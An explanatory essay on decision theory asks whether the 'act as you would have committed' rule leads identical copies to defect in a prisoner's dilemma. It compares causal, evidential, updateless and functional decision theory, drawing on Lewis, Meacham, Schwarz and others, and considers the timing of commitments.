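# Why "act as you would have committed" can lead identical agents to defect against each other

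## What are the commitment rule and the prisoner's dilemma against a copy?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One school within it advises an agent to do now whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. This advice, the commitment rule, grew out of puzzles in which somebody predicts your behaviour and treats you accordingly. In those puzzles, agents who follow the rule do much better than agents who don't. A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself resembles these puzzles. You and the copy will choose alike, and you would both rather cooperate together than defect together. Although it seems obvious that a sensible agent would have committed to cooperating, the rule recommends defection on one plain reading, because a commitment you make privately doesn't change the copy's choice.

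### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. Each gets off more lightly by confessing, whatever the other does, but both fare worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor), and confessing counts as defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the version about prisoners.

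Any numbers in the right order will do. The standard payoffs are these, with yours first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **You defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player can give up 1 to give the other 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only you cooperate, you lose 1 and the other player gains 2. So if you cooperate with probability x and the other player with probability y, your expected payoff is 2y − x, and the other's is 2x − y. Because the two terms add, the formula holds even when the two choices are correlated, which is useful for a game between copies. Not every prisoner's dilemma has payoffs that separate this way, but the one in the encyclopedia's story of Bill and Rose does. Each owns a cap in the colour the other prefers, and if you give yours away, you lose the same amount and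 help the other by the same amount whether or not you get a cap back.

One move strictly dominates another if it gives you a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here, by exactly 1 in each case. You get 2 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, because in every other outcome at least one player cooperates and would gain 1 by switching. Both definitions rely on unilateral evaluation, which means comparing your options while holding the other player's choice fixed.

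The game is also symmetric, meaning that the payoff table stays the same if the players swap roles. Symmetry gives the players the same problem, but it doesn't by itself make them choose alike. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player an average of 1/2, less than the 1 each gets from steady cooperation.

### Playing against a copy

Now suppose the other player is a copy, an agent that runs the same decision procedure as you. An exact copy also receives the same inputs, so if the procedure involves no randomness, you will both do the same thing. If it is random, you share the same probabilities, so x = y, but your actions may differ. You can't signal to the copy, and you don't care about its payoff.

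In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. They ask whether the first should act as though her decisions control both. They think the answer depends on where you draw the boundary around yourself. If you draw it around both robots, you are making a joint choice. You assume that the copy chooses whatever you choose, so cooperation is worth 1 and defection 0.

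The case is older than discussions of source code. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes a prisoner's dilemma between twins. It also gives the first published statement of Newcomb's problem, in which you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, and has left it empty otherwise.

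Ten years later, Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the thousand. This differs from Newcomb's problem only in having no predictor, and Lewis argues that Newcomb's problem doesn't need one. The prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as your million depends on some process whose result could have served as one. The obvious process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of you in a replica of your situation and watches what it does. The most readily available replica is your fellow prisoner, who faces the same choice. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems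 side by side, one for each prisoner.

The standard payoffs have this structure. Replacing the thousand with 1 and the million with 2, then subtracting 1 from every total, turns Lewis's table into the one above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez for the view that the two puzzles differ significantly, but that view seems harder to defend when the other player is an exact copy. Lewis's argument requires that the incentives carry over, that the choices be causally independent, and that a choice be good evidence about the other party. An exact copy meets all three conditions.

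What should you do, then? Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the two main theories with a single formula. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over the ways w that the world might be, u(w) is how much you value w, and cr(w : a) is your confidence in w on the supposition that you do a. The theories disagree about the supposing.

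Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Your act has no effect on the copy, so your estimate of y stays the same whether you cooperate, which gives 2y − 1, or defect, which gives 2y. You therefore defect, as Lewis would, however alike the two prisoners are and however sure they are that they will decide alike.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you have done it. You therefore cooperate, because learning that you cooperated tells you that your copy did too, so you expect 1, compared with 0 if you learn that you defected.

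EDT can recommend leaving the thousand even when the copy is imperfect. Lewis works out how good a replica has to be for the theories to disagree. He averages your confidence that the replica will match you if you take the thousand and your confidence that it will match you if you leave it. EDT recommends leaving the thousand if this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. With the standard payoffs, r is 1/2, so the threshold is 0.75.

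Two EDT agents who meet as copies get 1 each, while two CDT agents get nothing. People who favour EDT have long made the same objection about Newcomb's problem, asking why followers of CDT aren't rich if they are so rational. The usual reply is that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Meacham grants that this reply is consistent but finds it unsatisfying, because it wouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already accept CDT.

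### Acting as you would have committed

The commitment rule responds to a different problem, one that CDT and EDT share. Meacham takes the example of Satan's Apple from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. Eve values each piece by its size, but if she accepts infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. At each offer, she reasons that taking the piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

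Eve's successive decisions resemble the prisoners' choices in the prisoner's dilemma: each is sensible if she holds the rest fixed, but together they ruin her. If Eve could bind herself at the start to stop after some finite number of pieces, she would. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham objects that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and that pointing to it doesn't help the Eve who can't.

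Meacham's alternative, "cohesive decision theory", prescribes the acts that the agent would have bound herself to if she had been able. It works in two steps. First, score whole strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a problem includes her beliefs at the time. It is a kind of response rule, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. Its score is

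CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

which is the earlier formula with a strategy CS in place of an act, and with the agent's *initial* credences ic and utilities iu in place of her current ones. Then, in the problem actually before her, the agent performs whatever act the best-scoring strategy picks out. She needs no willpower and no earlier vow, and what she has learned still matters, because the strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. It just doesn't enter into the scoring.

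The rule's recommendation could depend on what "initial" means. It could refer to the first beliefs the agent ever had, though Meacham finds that arbitrary. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence at all, and also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Only the first reading identifies a time when the agent could actually have committed to anything.

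Demski and Garrabrant state the rule while describing updateless decision theory (UDT), which follows the policy that looks best from before you observe anything. The agent should do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". They illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob, who is good at reasoning about her, will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at p = 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding is better *ex ante*, that is, judged from before she sees the card, so the rule has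 her hide the low card and lose 25 cents that she could have kept.

Demski and Garrabrant add the limitation that the earlier self must be able to foresee every situation that might come up. This is a lot to require of a small agent in a large world, but the prisoner's dilemma is small enough that the limitation isn't a problem.

The most recent version of the rule comes from Schmied (2026), *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. The paper addresses work that grew up around the online forum LessWrong, including functional decision theory (FDT), on which you choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Many academic philosophers find FDT's recommendations absurd. Schmied suggests keeping the recommendations but presenting them as a theory of commitment rather than of rational choice. Everyone agrees that binding yourself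 in advance can be beneficial, so Schmied proposes making one "great commitment" now, to do from here on whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory can go on studying which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studies what the great commitment covers. Schmied calls the commitment good by definition but admits that it isn't yet clear what "good to have been precommitted to" means.

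*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that every decision theory that takes your observations into account has an updateless counterpart, which makes the choices your past self would have agreed to commit to. There is an updateless CDT and an updateless EDT, just as Meacham's formula has a causal and an evidential version. So the commitment rule can be combined with either CDT or EDT. It changes what you evaluate and the standpoint you evaluate it from, but you still have to decide how to suppose that you had committed.

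### Where the rule works

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a case where the rule works well. You are dying of thirst in a desert and have no money with you. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take you to town only if they predict you will pay them $1,000 on arrival. Nothing will force you to pay once you are there.

If you reached the town, paying would have no good effects, so under CDT you should keep the money. The same is true under EDT, because you would already know that you were safe, and learning that you had paid would only tell you that you were $1,000 poorer. But the driver can tell in the desert that you would reason this way in town, and so drives on without you.

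Under the commitment rule, you compare what each commitment would have been worth. Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time and being rescued is worth L dollars to you. Committing to pay would have given you a 99% chance of rescue at a price of $1,000, which is worth 0.99 × (L − 1,000). If you had committed to refusing, you would have been rescued only if the driver predicted wrongly, which is worth 0.01 × L. Paying is better whenever L is more than about $1,010. Anyone who follows the rule and values their life above that will pay in town, and they usually get rescued because the driver predicts that they will pay.

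*Achilles Heels* treats this case as equivalent to a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes. An agent following CDT or EDT who sees the million will take the extra thousand as well, so a good predictor rarely puts the million there for such an agent. With a 99% reliable predictor, the agent can expect about $11,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates that a binding promise to one-box if the million is there would raise this to $990,010, and that followers of either theory would make the promise if they had the chance. An agent that acts as it would ideally have promised gets the same result without needing a chance to promise.

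In the desert case, it makes no difference whether you reason causally or evidentially about the commitment, as long as you imagine making it before the driver assesses you. The driver responds to what you are going to do, so changing your commitment changes the driver's decision. Bob responds to Alice's policy in the same way. A copy in another room runs the same procedure as you, but it reaches its decision without responding to you.

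Whether you would have wanted to commit to cooperating with the copy depends on when you imagine committing. If you commit before the copy is made, it inherits the commitment, so even a follower of CDT would commit to cooperating, for a payoff of 1 each. If the copy already exists, a follower of CDT has no such reason to commit. Meacham describes a parallel case in which Newcomb's predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist who is free to bind herself will still take both boxes, because no commitment she makes can affect the prediction. Schmied also notes that when the other party is similar to you, you still need the right account of what would have happened had you committed otherwise, but sets this aside as a separate issue. In a game against a copy, whether you would have wanted to commit to cooperating depends mostly on that account.

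It is also unclear what you would be committing. It might be your own act, the act of everyone who runs your procedure, or a response rule that makes your act depend on what you learn about the other player. Meacham touches on this in a footnote, proposing a "global" strategy that assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. You find the global strategy that scores best by your own utilities and do your part in it. Suppose you and your copy count as two agents, who may receive different instructions. With the standard payoffs, the best plan for you is to defect while the copy cooperates, which gives you 2. The copy, working from its own utilities, prefers the plan in which it defects and you cooperate. Each of you follows your own preferred plan, so you both defect and get 0. If the two of you count as one agent with one set of instructions, the best plan is to cooperate, and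 you both get 1.

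## How does reasoning about prior commitments end in defection against a copy?

Suppose the copy already exists and sits in another room. You have never committed yourself to anything, but you follow the commitment rule, so you work out what you should have committed to. If you think about the commitment's value as a causal decision theorist would, you reason like this:

1. Imagine the moment just before the game, when you could still have bound yourself to a move.
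2. Ask which commitment would have paid you most.
3. Your commitment binds only you. The copy can't see it, and it has no causal effect on what the copy does.
4. So hold the copy's probability of cooperating at some number q, the same number whichever commitment you consider.
5. Committing to cooperate is then worth 2q − 1 and committing to defect is worth 2q. Defecting wins by 1, whatever q is.
6. You therefore defect, as you would have committed to doing.
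7. The copy reasons in the same way and defects too. You each get 0, although you would each have got 1 by cooperating.

Noticing where this reasoning leads and starting again doesn't change the result. If you realise at step 7 that the copy will defect, and go back and set q to 0, committing to cooperate is worth −1 and committing to defect is worth 0. If you start out hopeful and set q to 1, committing to cooperate is worth 1 and committing to defect is worth 2.

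The commitment doesn't change the arithmetic. Imagining an earlier moment gives you a second prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, in which the moves are "commit to cooperating" and "commit to defecting". A follower of CDT who had made no commitment would give each move the same value as the commitment to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find the same gap of 1 with different payoffs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

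### Would it help if the copy could see your commitment?

People usually make commitments so that others will notice them. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmailing him. If Donald refused to pay and exposed her, they would both suffer, so once she has made her demand, he does better to pay. Stormy can work this out, so she blackmails him. If she knew that Donald would expose her even though he would suffer too, she would leave him alone, so a visible commitment would help him by changing what is best for her.

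In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment can't do this. Suppose the copy sees your commitment before it moves, and then does whatever pays it most:

| Your visible commitment | Copy's payoff if it cooperates | Copy's payoff if it defects | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The copy defects either way, so you lose 1 by committing to cooperate. You might have done better by keeping the commitment secret, since it would then have been worth 2q − 1, which is more than −1 if there is any chance of the copy cooperating. Defection is dominant, meaning it is the copy's best response whatever you do, so telling the copy what you will do can't make it cooperate.

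A copy that has seen your commitment is no longer an exact copy, because it has received an input that you haven't. The table also assumes that each of you cooperates or defects unconditionally. You could do better by committing to cooperate only if the copy does, but then you both need a way to check the condition, which is the problem that program equilibrium addresses.

Parfit's hitchhiker is different because the driver's act depends on yours, so committing to pay is worth much more than committing to refuse. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), being rescued is worth $1,000,000.

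If we hold the driver's behaviour fixed, as step 4 does with the copy's, your probability of being rescued is r whatever you commit to. Paying is then worth r × $999,000 and refusing is worth r × $1,000,000, so you should refuse. Unilateral evaluation would therefore make the commitment rule fail in the case that makes it attractive. Nobody evaluates the hitchhiker's commitment this way, because your chance of rescue obviously depends on whether you are going to pay.

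### Which step fails?

Instead of using a single q, let the copy cooperate with probability c if you commit to cooperating and d if you commit to defecting. The two commitments are now worth 2c − 1 and 2d, so committing to cooperate is better whenever

c − d > 1/2

Step 4 sets this difference to zero. If you assume instead that an exact, deterministic copy does whatever you do, the difference is 1 and cooperating is worth much more than defecting. Cooperating can still be better when the copy is imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, and takes this to mean that if you suppose you cooperate, the other agent cooperates with probability 0.8. If the same holds for defection, the difference is 0.6, and cooperating is worth 0.6 compared with 0.4 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein likewise think it prudent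 to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match your move 90% of the time. With the standard payoffs, cooperating would then be worth 0.8, compared with 0.2 for defecting.

The assumption in step 4 is easy to miss because step 3 is true. Your commitment binds only you and doesn't affect the copy. But it doesn't follow that the copy's choice would have stayed the same if you had committed differently. To conclude that, you have to assume that your commitment could have changed while everything it doesn't affect stayed the same. A copy would have made the same commitment as you, for the same reasons.

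Soares and Fallenstein consider a case where one agent can be changed without changing the other. A programmer can alter one agent's code after the copying but before the game. They agree with CDT that the programmer should make that agent defect. With the standard payoffs, the altered agent would then get 2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. But this change comes from outside, and once the programmer has made it, the two agents are no longer copies. When an agent reaches a commitment by its own reasoning, its copy reasons the same way and reaches the same commitment.

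*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an experiment that clarifies the same distinction. To find out what CDT needs to know, you could in principle gather agents similar to yourself, assign them actions at random, and record how they fare. To evaluate commitments, you would assign decision rules instead. The assignments must come from outside the system, so that a predictor, for instance, couldn't have foreseen them. If you ran this experiment on pairs of copies and assigned a rule to only one member of each pair, the agents you assigned to defect would do better by 1 on average. This correctly estimates what happens when an experimenter chooses for one copy, but not how agents fare when they choose for themselves, because then both members of a pair choose alike.

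The paper also distinguishes two ways to imagine your policy changing. In one, the physical result of compiling your source code changes, which affects only you. In the other, the code compiles differently everywhere, so the copy's policy changes too. The commitment rule doesn't specify which to imagine.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT's way of imagining such changes is defective. Their example is Carl, a follower of CDT who has just walked away from a perfect Newcomb predictor with $1,000. Carl thinks that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing. For that to happen, a predictor he knows to be perfect would have had to make a mistake. Similarly, an agent that has just defected against an exact copy thinks that cooperating would have got it −1, but this could happen only if two identical deterministic agents with identical inputs did different things.

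Schwarz objects that this misdescribes CDT. When causal theorists ask what would have happened if you had taken one box, they imagine that your decision function chose one box, not that it chose two while your hand took one. This seems a fair defence for a lone agent. It helps less when there is a copy, because the same function is running in the other room, and CDT assumes that its answer there would have stayed the same.

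### Is the commitment rule wrong, or just incomplete?

The rule is better described as incomplete than as wrong, even though two copies that follow it get 0 when they could have had 1. It recommends cooperation or defection depending on what else you assume changes when your commitment does, so it gives no advice about copies until someone specifies that assumption.

Meacham's formula for scoring strategies has a causal and an evidential version, and it leaves open which to use. *Characterising Decision Theories* works out the consequences of each. Its "updateless CDT" chooses the policy with the best causal effects, ignoring what the agent has observed. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem whether or not the boxes are transparent, but it defects against a twin. Updateless EDT and FDT also one-box in both cases, but they cooperate with the twin.

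According to the paper, updatelessness makes no difference in the "twin" version of any normal-form game, where each player makes a single choice without observing anything. Updatelessness means evaluating your choice as if you hadn't yet made your observations, and here there are none to ignore. So whether you already favour defecting or cooperating against an existing copy, the commitment rule gives you no reason to switch. The result can change if you imagine committing before the copy was made, but that is a different commitment.

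Schmied sets aside the question of what else would have been different and so in effect treats the rule as incomplete, though Schmied suggests in a footnote that combining it with EDT works. This division is reasonable, but the whole dispute about copies falls under the question that was set aside.

This also limits a main argument for FDT. Since followers of both CDT and EDT would precommit to one-boxing with transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. But followers of CDT would not choose to precommit to cooperating with a copy that already exists, so the argument does not support cooperation in that case.

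FDT gets cooperation in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that your choice and your twin's both "subjunctively depend" on the same decision function, much as two calculators working out the same sum depend on the same arithmetic, however far apart they are. So when you imagine your function giving a different answer, you imagine your twin's answer changing too.

A deterministic function can't give a different answer to the same input, so FDT requires you to reason about something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Schwarz worries that if such reasoning works like a proof by contradiction, anything would follow from the impossible supposition. *Characterising Decision Theories* adds that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could discover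 the facts it needs. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it needs only correlations that you could observe by watching similar agents choose.

### Why causal theorists defend defection

Causal decision theorists can accept all seven steps and say that defection is rational and that the copies who each got 0 were simply in a bad situation.

Lewis's reason to defect is that your choice would not have changed the other prisoner's. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a discussion of Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, states the principle behind arguments like this: you should never pick an option when you can identify another that you know would leave you better off. If "would" is read causally, cooperating with the copy violates this principle, because it leaves you worse off by 1 whatever the copy does.

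In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers the old question of why causal theorists aren't rich by saying that in Newcomb's problem they never had any choice about whether to have a million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Someone who has defected against a copy can give the same reply. Given that the copy was going to defect, getting 1 was never an option, and they chose 0 over −1.

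Lewis thinks that only ordinary counterfactuals, which hold the past fixed, should guide your choice. The claim that the copy would have cooperated if you had relies instead on what he calls "back-tracking". You start from a different choice, infer that something earlier must have been different to produce it, and then infer that other things would have been different as a result.

Lewis doesn't expect this to persuade evidential theorists, because causal theorists can't construct a case that does to EDT what Newcomb's problem does to CDT. Suppose a predictor wanted to reward whichever choice EDT considers irrational. Once it had convincingly announced which choice it would reward, EDT would recommend that choice. The predictor would then have to reward a choice that EDT both recommends and considers irrational, which is impossible. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

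Among later papers, *Richness and rationality* also argues that the question about riches doesn't settle whether CDT is an adequate theory. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow writes a dialogue in which a two-boxer named Chloe comes to think that rational people are distinguished by the wealth they create in the long run, not the wealth they have. If creating wealth means adding to what you would otherwise have got, a causal theorist could say that each defector creates 1 for themselves and is unlucky that the copy defects too.

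Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, applies the causal view to twins. Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if they both confess and one year if they both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing is dominant, so Schwarz thinks it is the rational choice and finds FDT's advice to stay silent "insane". Schwarz admits this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

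Schwarz has a more substantial objection to the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who face the *same* situation, those who confess always do better. But if you compare different kinds of people, and include how their dispositions affect the situations they face, the twins who stay silent do better, serving one year each instead of five. Schwarz grants this in a comment on the post but thinks the relevant question is what Twinky should do, and that she should confess.

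Schwarz also suggests building agents that care about each other, which is another way to get cooperation. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent is better for her. If the clone confesses, it is no worse, because the two sentences add up to ten years either way. With the standard payoffs, suppose you care about the copy's payoff w times as much as your own. Cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the copy's by 2, so you should cooperate whenever 2w − 1 is positive, or w is more than 1/2. This works even under CDT. It may well be good advice for designing agents, but it doesn't help in the original problem, where you don't care about the copy at all.

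### How good is the defence?

Lewis's reply seems less convincing in the game against a copy than in Newcomb's problem. There, you can blame the predictor, who set out to reward people for leaving money behind. Nobody rewards irrationality in the game against a copy, and you face a defector only because the copy followed the same theory as you.

A causal theorist can answer that any two selfish people will defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and that it's no objection to a theory of individual choice that individuals sometimes do badly together. That is a good answer for strangers, but it ignores the fact that you can never get the lone defector's 2 against an exact copy. Schwarz prefers to judge theories by how well they do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On this test, CDT gets credit because defecting against a cooperating copy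 earns 2 instead of 1, even though no follower of CDT will ever meet an exact copy that cooperates while they defect. Schwarz has fallible predictors and imperfect twins in mind, so the favourable case is possible, but it may be very rare. If copies match 99% of the time whichever move they make, cooperators average 0.98 and defectors 0.02.

It is harder to show that cooperative dispositions do better in general. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. You can't say which disposition is better unless you know which problem you are more likely to face.

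Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like this by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what you do in the problem at hand. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. The game against a copy looks fair, since nobody inspects what you would do in another game. But causal theorists can say that its outcome also depends on the copy's move, which you don't control. So you can't decide whether the game is fair without first deciding whether to hold q fixed.

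Letting other people's choices vary with your own can also lead to bad results. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make their life miserable. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and they end up much worse off than a follower of CDT would. Schwarz objects that FDT evaluates a choice by the consequences of everyone following its advice, including people who chose long ago.

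Causal theorists sometimes use EDT's own problems to weaken the objection that followers of CDT end up poorer. Meacham discusses an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Followers of EDT then always back the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. They can expect to lose $7 over the series, while followers of CDT ignore the predictor, back the Yankees, and can expect to win $7.

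The commitment rule does help here. Meacham notes that an evidential theorist who could bind herself before hearing the predictions would commit to backing the Yankees. Someone who combines EDT with the commitment rule therefore wins the $7 and also cooperates with a copy. Someone who combines CDT with the rule also wins the $7 but gets 0 against a copy that already exists.

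## Does it matter when the commitment would have been made?

The timing matters a great deal under causal decision theory (CDT). The reasoning that led to defection assumed that your copy already existed when you made the commitment. If you imagine committing before you were copied, CDT recommends cooperation.

### Three dates

Suppose a technician duplicates you at noon, and the two resulting agents play the game at one o'clock for the standard payoffs. Call the agent before noon the ancestor.

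If you bind yourself at eleven, both later agents inherit the commitment. Cooperating gets them 1 each and defecting gets them 0, so a follower of CDT commits to cooperating.

If you first think of committing at half past twelve, your commitment affects only your own choice. Under CDT, you then commit to defecting, as in the earlier derivation.

In the third case, the machines have no common ancestor. Two engineers who have never heard of each other happen to build the same machine, and the two machines end up playing each other. They run the same procedure on the same inputs, but one commitment could never have covered both. The earliest either machine could have committed is when its engineer switched it on, and by then a commitment would have covered only that machine. Asking what the engineers would have committed their machines to only moves the problem back a step, because two engineers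 who independently arrive at the same design are in much the same position as the machines.

With q as the probability that the copy cooperates, CDT values the commitments like this:

| When you commit | Whom it binds | Commit to cooperating | Commit to defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Both agents | 1 | 0 |
| After the copying | Only you | 2q − 1 | 2q |
| Any time, with no common ancestor | Only you | 2q − 1 | 2q |

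Under EDT, every row would read 1 and 0, however the two of you came to be alike.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same dependence on timing in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT who can sign a binding contract to take one box will sign only if the predictor hasn't yet made the prediction. The paper also proves that CDT gives the same values whether you intervene on your next action alone or on your whole future policy. So long-range planning can lead a follower of CDT to cooperate only if the plan begins before the copying.

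Suppose you don't know whether the copying has happened, and let p be the probability that it is still to come. Committing to cooperate is worth p + (1 − p)(2q − 1), and committing to defect is worth (1 − p)2q. The first minus the second is 2p − 1, so a CDT agent commits to cooperating if p > 1/2. An agent that will learn the date before it plays can do better by committing to cooperate only with copies that split off after the commitment.

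### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would find that kind of conditional commitment useful. "Son-of-CDT" is decision theorists' name for the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites its own code at 7am. Anyone who reads or copies the code after that gets the new version, so the agent has a causal reason to choose code that cooperates with later copies and one-boxes for later predictors. The rewrite can't affect copies made before 7am or predictions based on code read before then. On the usual account, Son-of-CDT therefore takes into account correlations that form after 7am and ignores older ones.

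This can have odd results. Suppose a technician duplicates a CDT agent at 6am, both copies rewrite themselves at 7am, and the technician duplicates each of them again at 8am. All four agents now run the same code. Two that split at 8am will cooperate and get 1 each, but two whose lines split at 6am will defect and get 0 each, even if they meet again ten years later.

The relevant time is when the information left the agent, even if nobody uses it until later. Soares and Fallenstein describe a rogue researcher who obtains an agent's original source code and considers blackmailing it with a computer virus. The agent can then modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. It would benefit from making itself refuse to pay, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would leave it alone. But the agent's new choices can't causally affect what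 the researcher finds in the old code, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent, and any successor it would choose, will pay.

One objection to the usual account is that a CDT agent would choose a successor with no cutoff date. For example, if the agent wants as many paperclips as possible, a successor that also respected older correlations would win more money in Newcomb problems and could make more paperclips with it. The CDT agent can create this successor and, on this view, has no reason not to.

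But a predictor who scanned the agent at 6am has already filled the box or left it empty, so the CDT agent expects a one-boxing successor to leave $1,000 behind. The objection works only if the predictor makes a new prediction about the successor, and in that case the correlation forms after 7am anyway.

Another objection is that Son-of-CDT would cooperate less than the usual account implies. A stranger who can't check whether the agent has changed will treat it the same either way, so making itself cooperate with that stranger would lower its payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. Even if the stranger guesses how the agent will behave, which could be seen as a rough way of reading its code, CDT still counts the guess as fixed if it rests on what such agents were generally like before 7am.

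I think the usual account holds if "formed after 7am" means that the new code causally influenced the other party. Describing Son-of-CDT as following FDT with a cutoff date may still be misleading, because the CDT agent could replace itself with a table listing a response to every situation, chosen to maximise its expected utility as of 7am. That table needn't match any decision theory that people have written down.

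### What does the ancestor want?

The ancestor's commitment gets 1 for each copy, but if everyone involved is selfish, it isn't obvious why the ancestor should care about both.

After noon, each copy cares only about itself. But before noon, an ancestor who cares about its own future seems to have reason to care about both copies, because both will remember its life and carry on from it, and neither has a better claim to be the real continuation.

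The simpler view is that the ancestor's preferences cover both copies and each copy's preferences are narrower. The alternative, that the ancestor cares about only one person and doesn't yet know which copy that will be, seems hard to defend. The ancestor can know everything about the duplication, including what will happen in each room, and there doesn't seem to be a further fact about which copy will be "me".

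If that is right, the cooperation depends on the ancestor's preferences as well as its commitment. The ancestor counts both payoffs, so it sees each act of cooperation as a gain of 1, while a selfish copy sees a loss of 1. The ancestor has to bind the copies only because they will stop caring about each other. If it instead made sure that they kept counting both payoffs, they would cooperate in this game without a commitment, like the twins who cared about each other's sentences.

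The ancestor doesn't always need to value both copies equally to commit them to cooperating. Suppose it puts weight v on the copy in the left-hand room and 1 − v on the other. If the copies are exact, they must do the same thing, so cooperation is worth v + (1 − v), or 1, and defection is worth 0. Even an ancestor who cares only about the left-hand copy will commit to cooperating. But if the copies can tell which room they are in, the ancestor could have the left-hand copy defect while the other cooperates, which is worth 2v − (1 − v), or 3v − 1. This is more than 1 when v is above 2/3. By symmetry, mutual cooperation is best in this case only if v lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

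A selfish copy can therefore accept everything about the ancestor's commitment and still question whether it is relevant to the copy's own choice, because the ancestor wanted both copies to do well and the copy cares only about itself.

### Which earlier standpoint?

The commitment rule is meant for agents who never actually committed, so they have to decide when to imagine having done so. A follower of CDT with an ancestor cooperates if it imagines committing at eleven o'clock and defects if it imagines committing at half past twelve, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either time.

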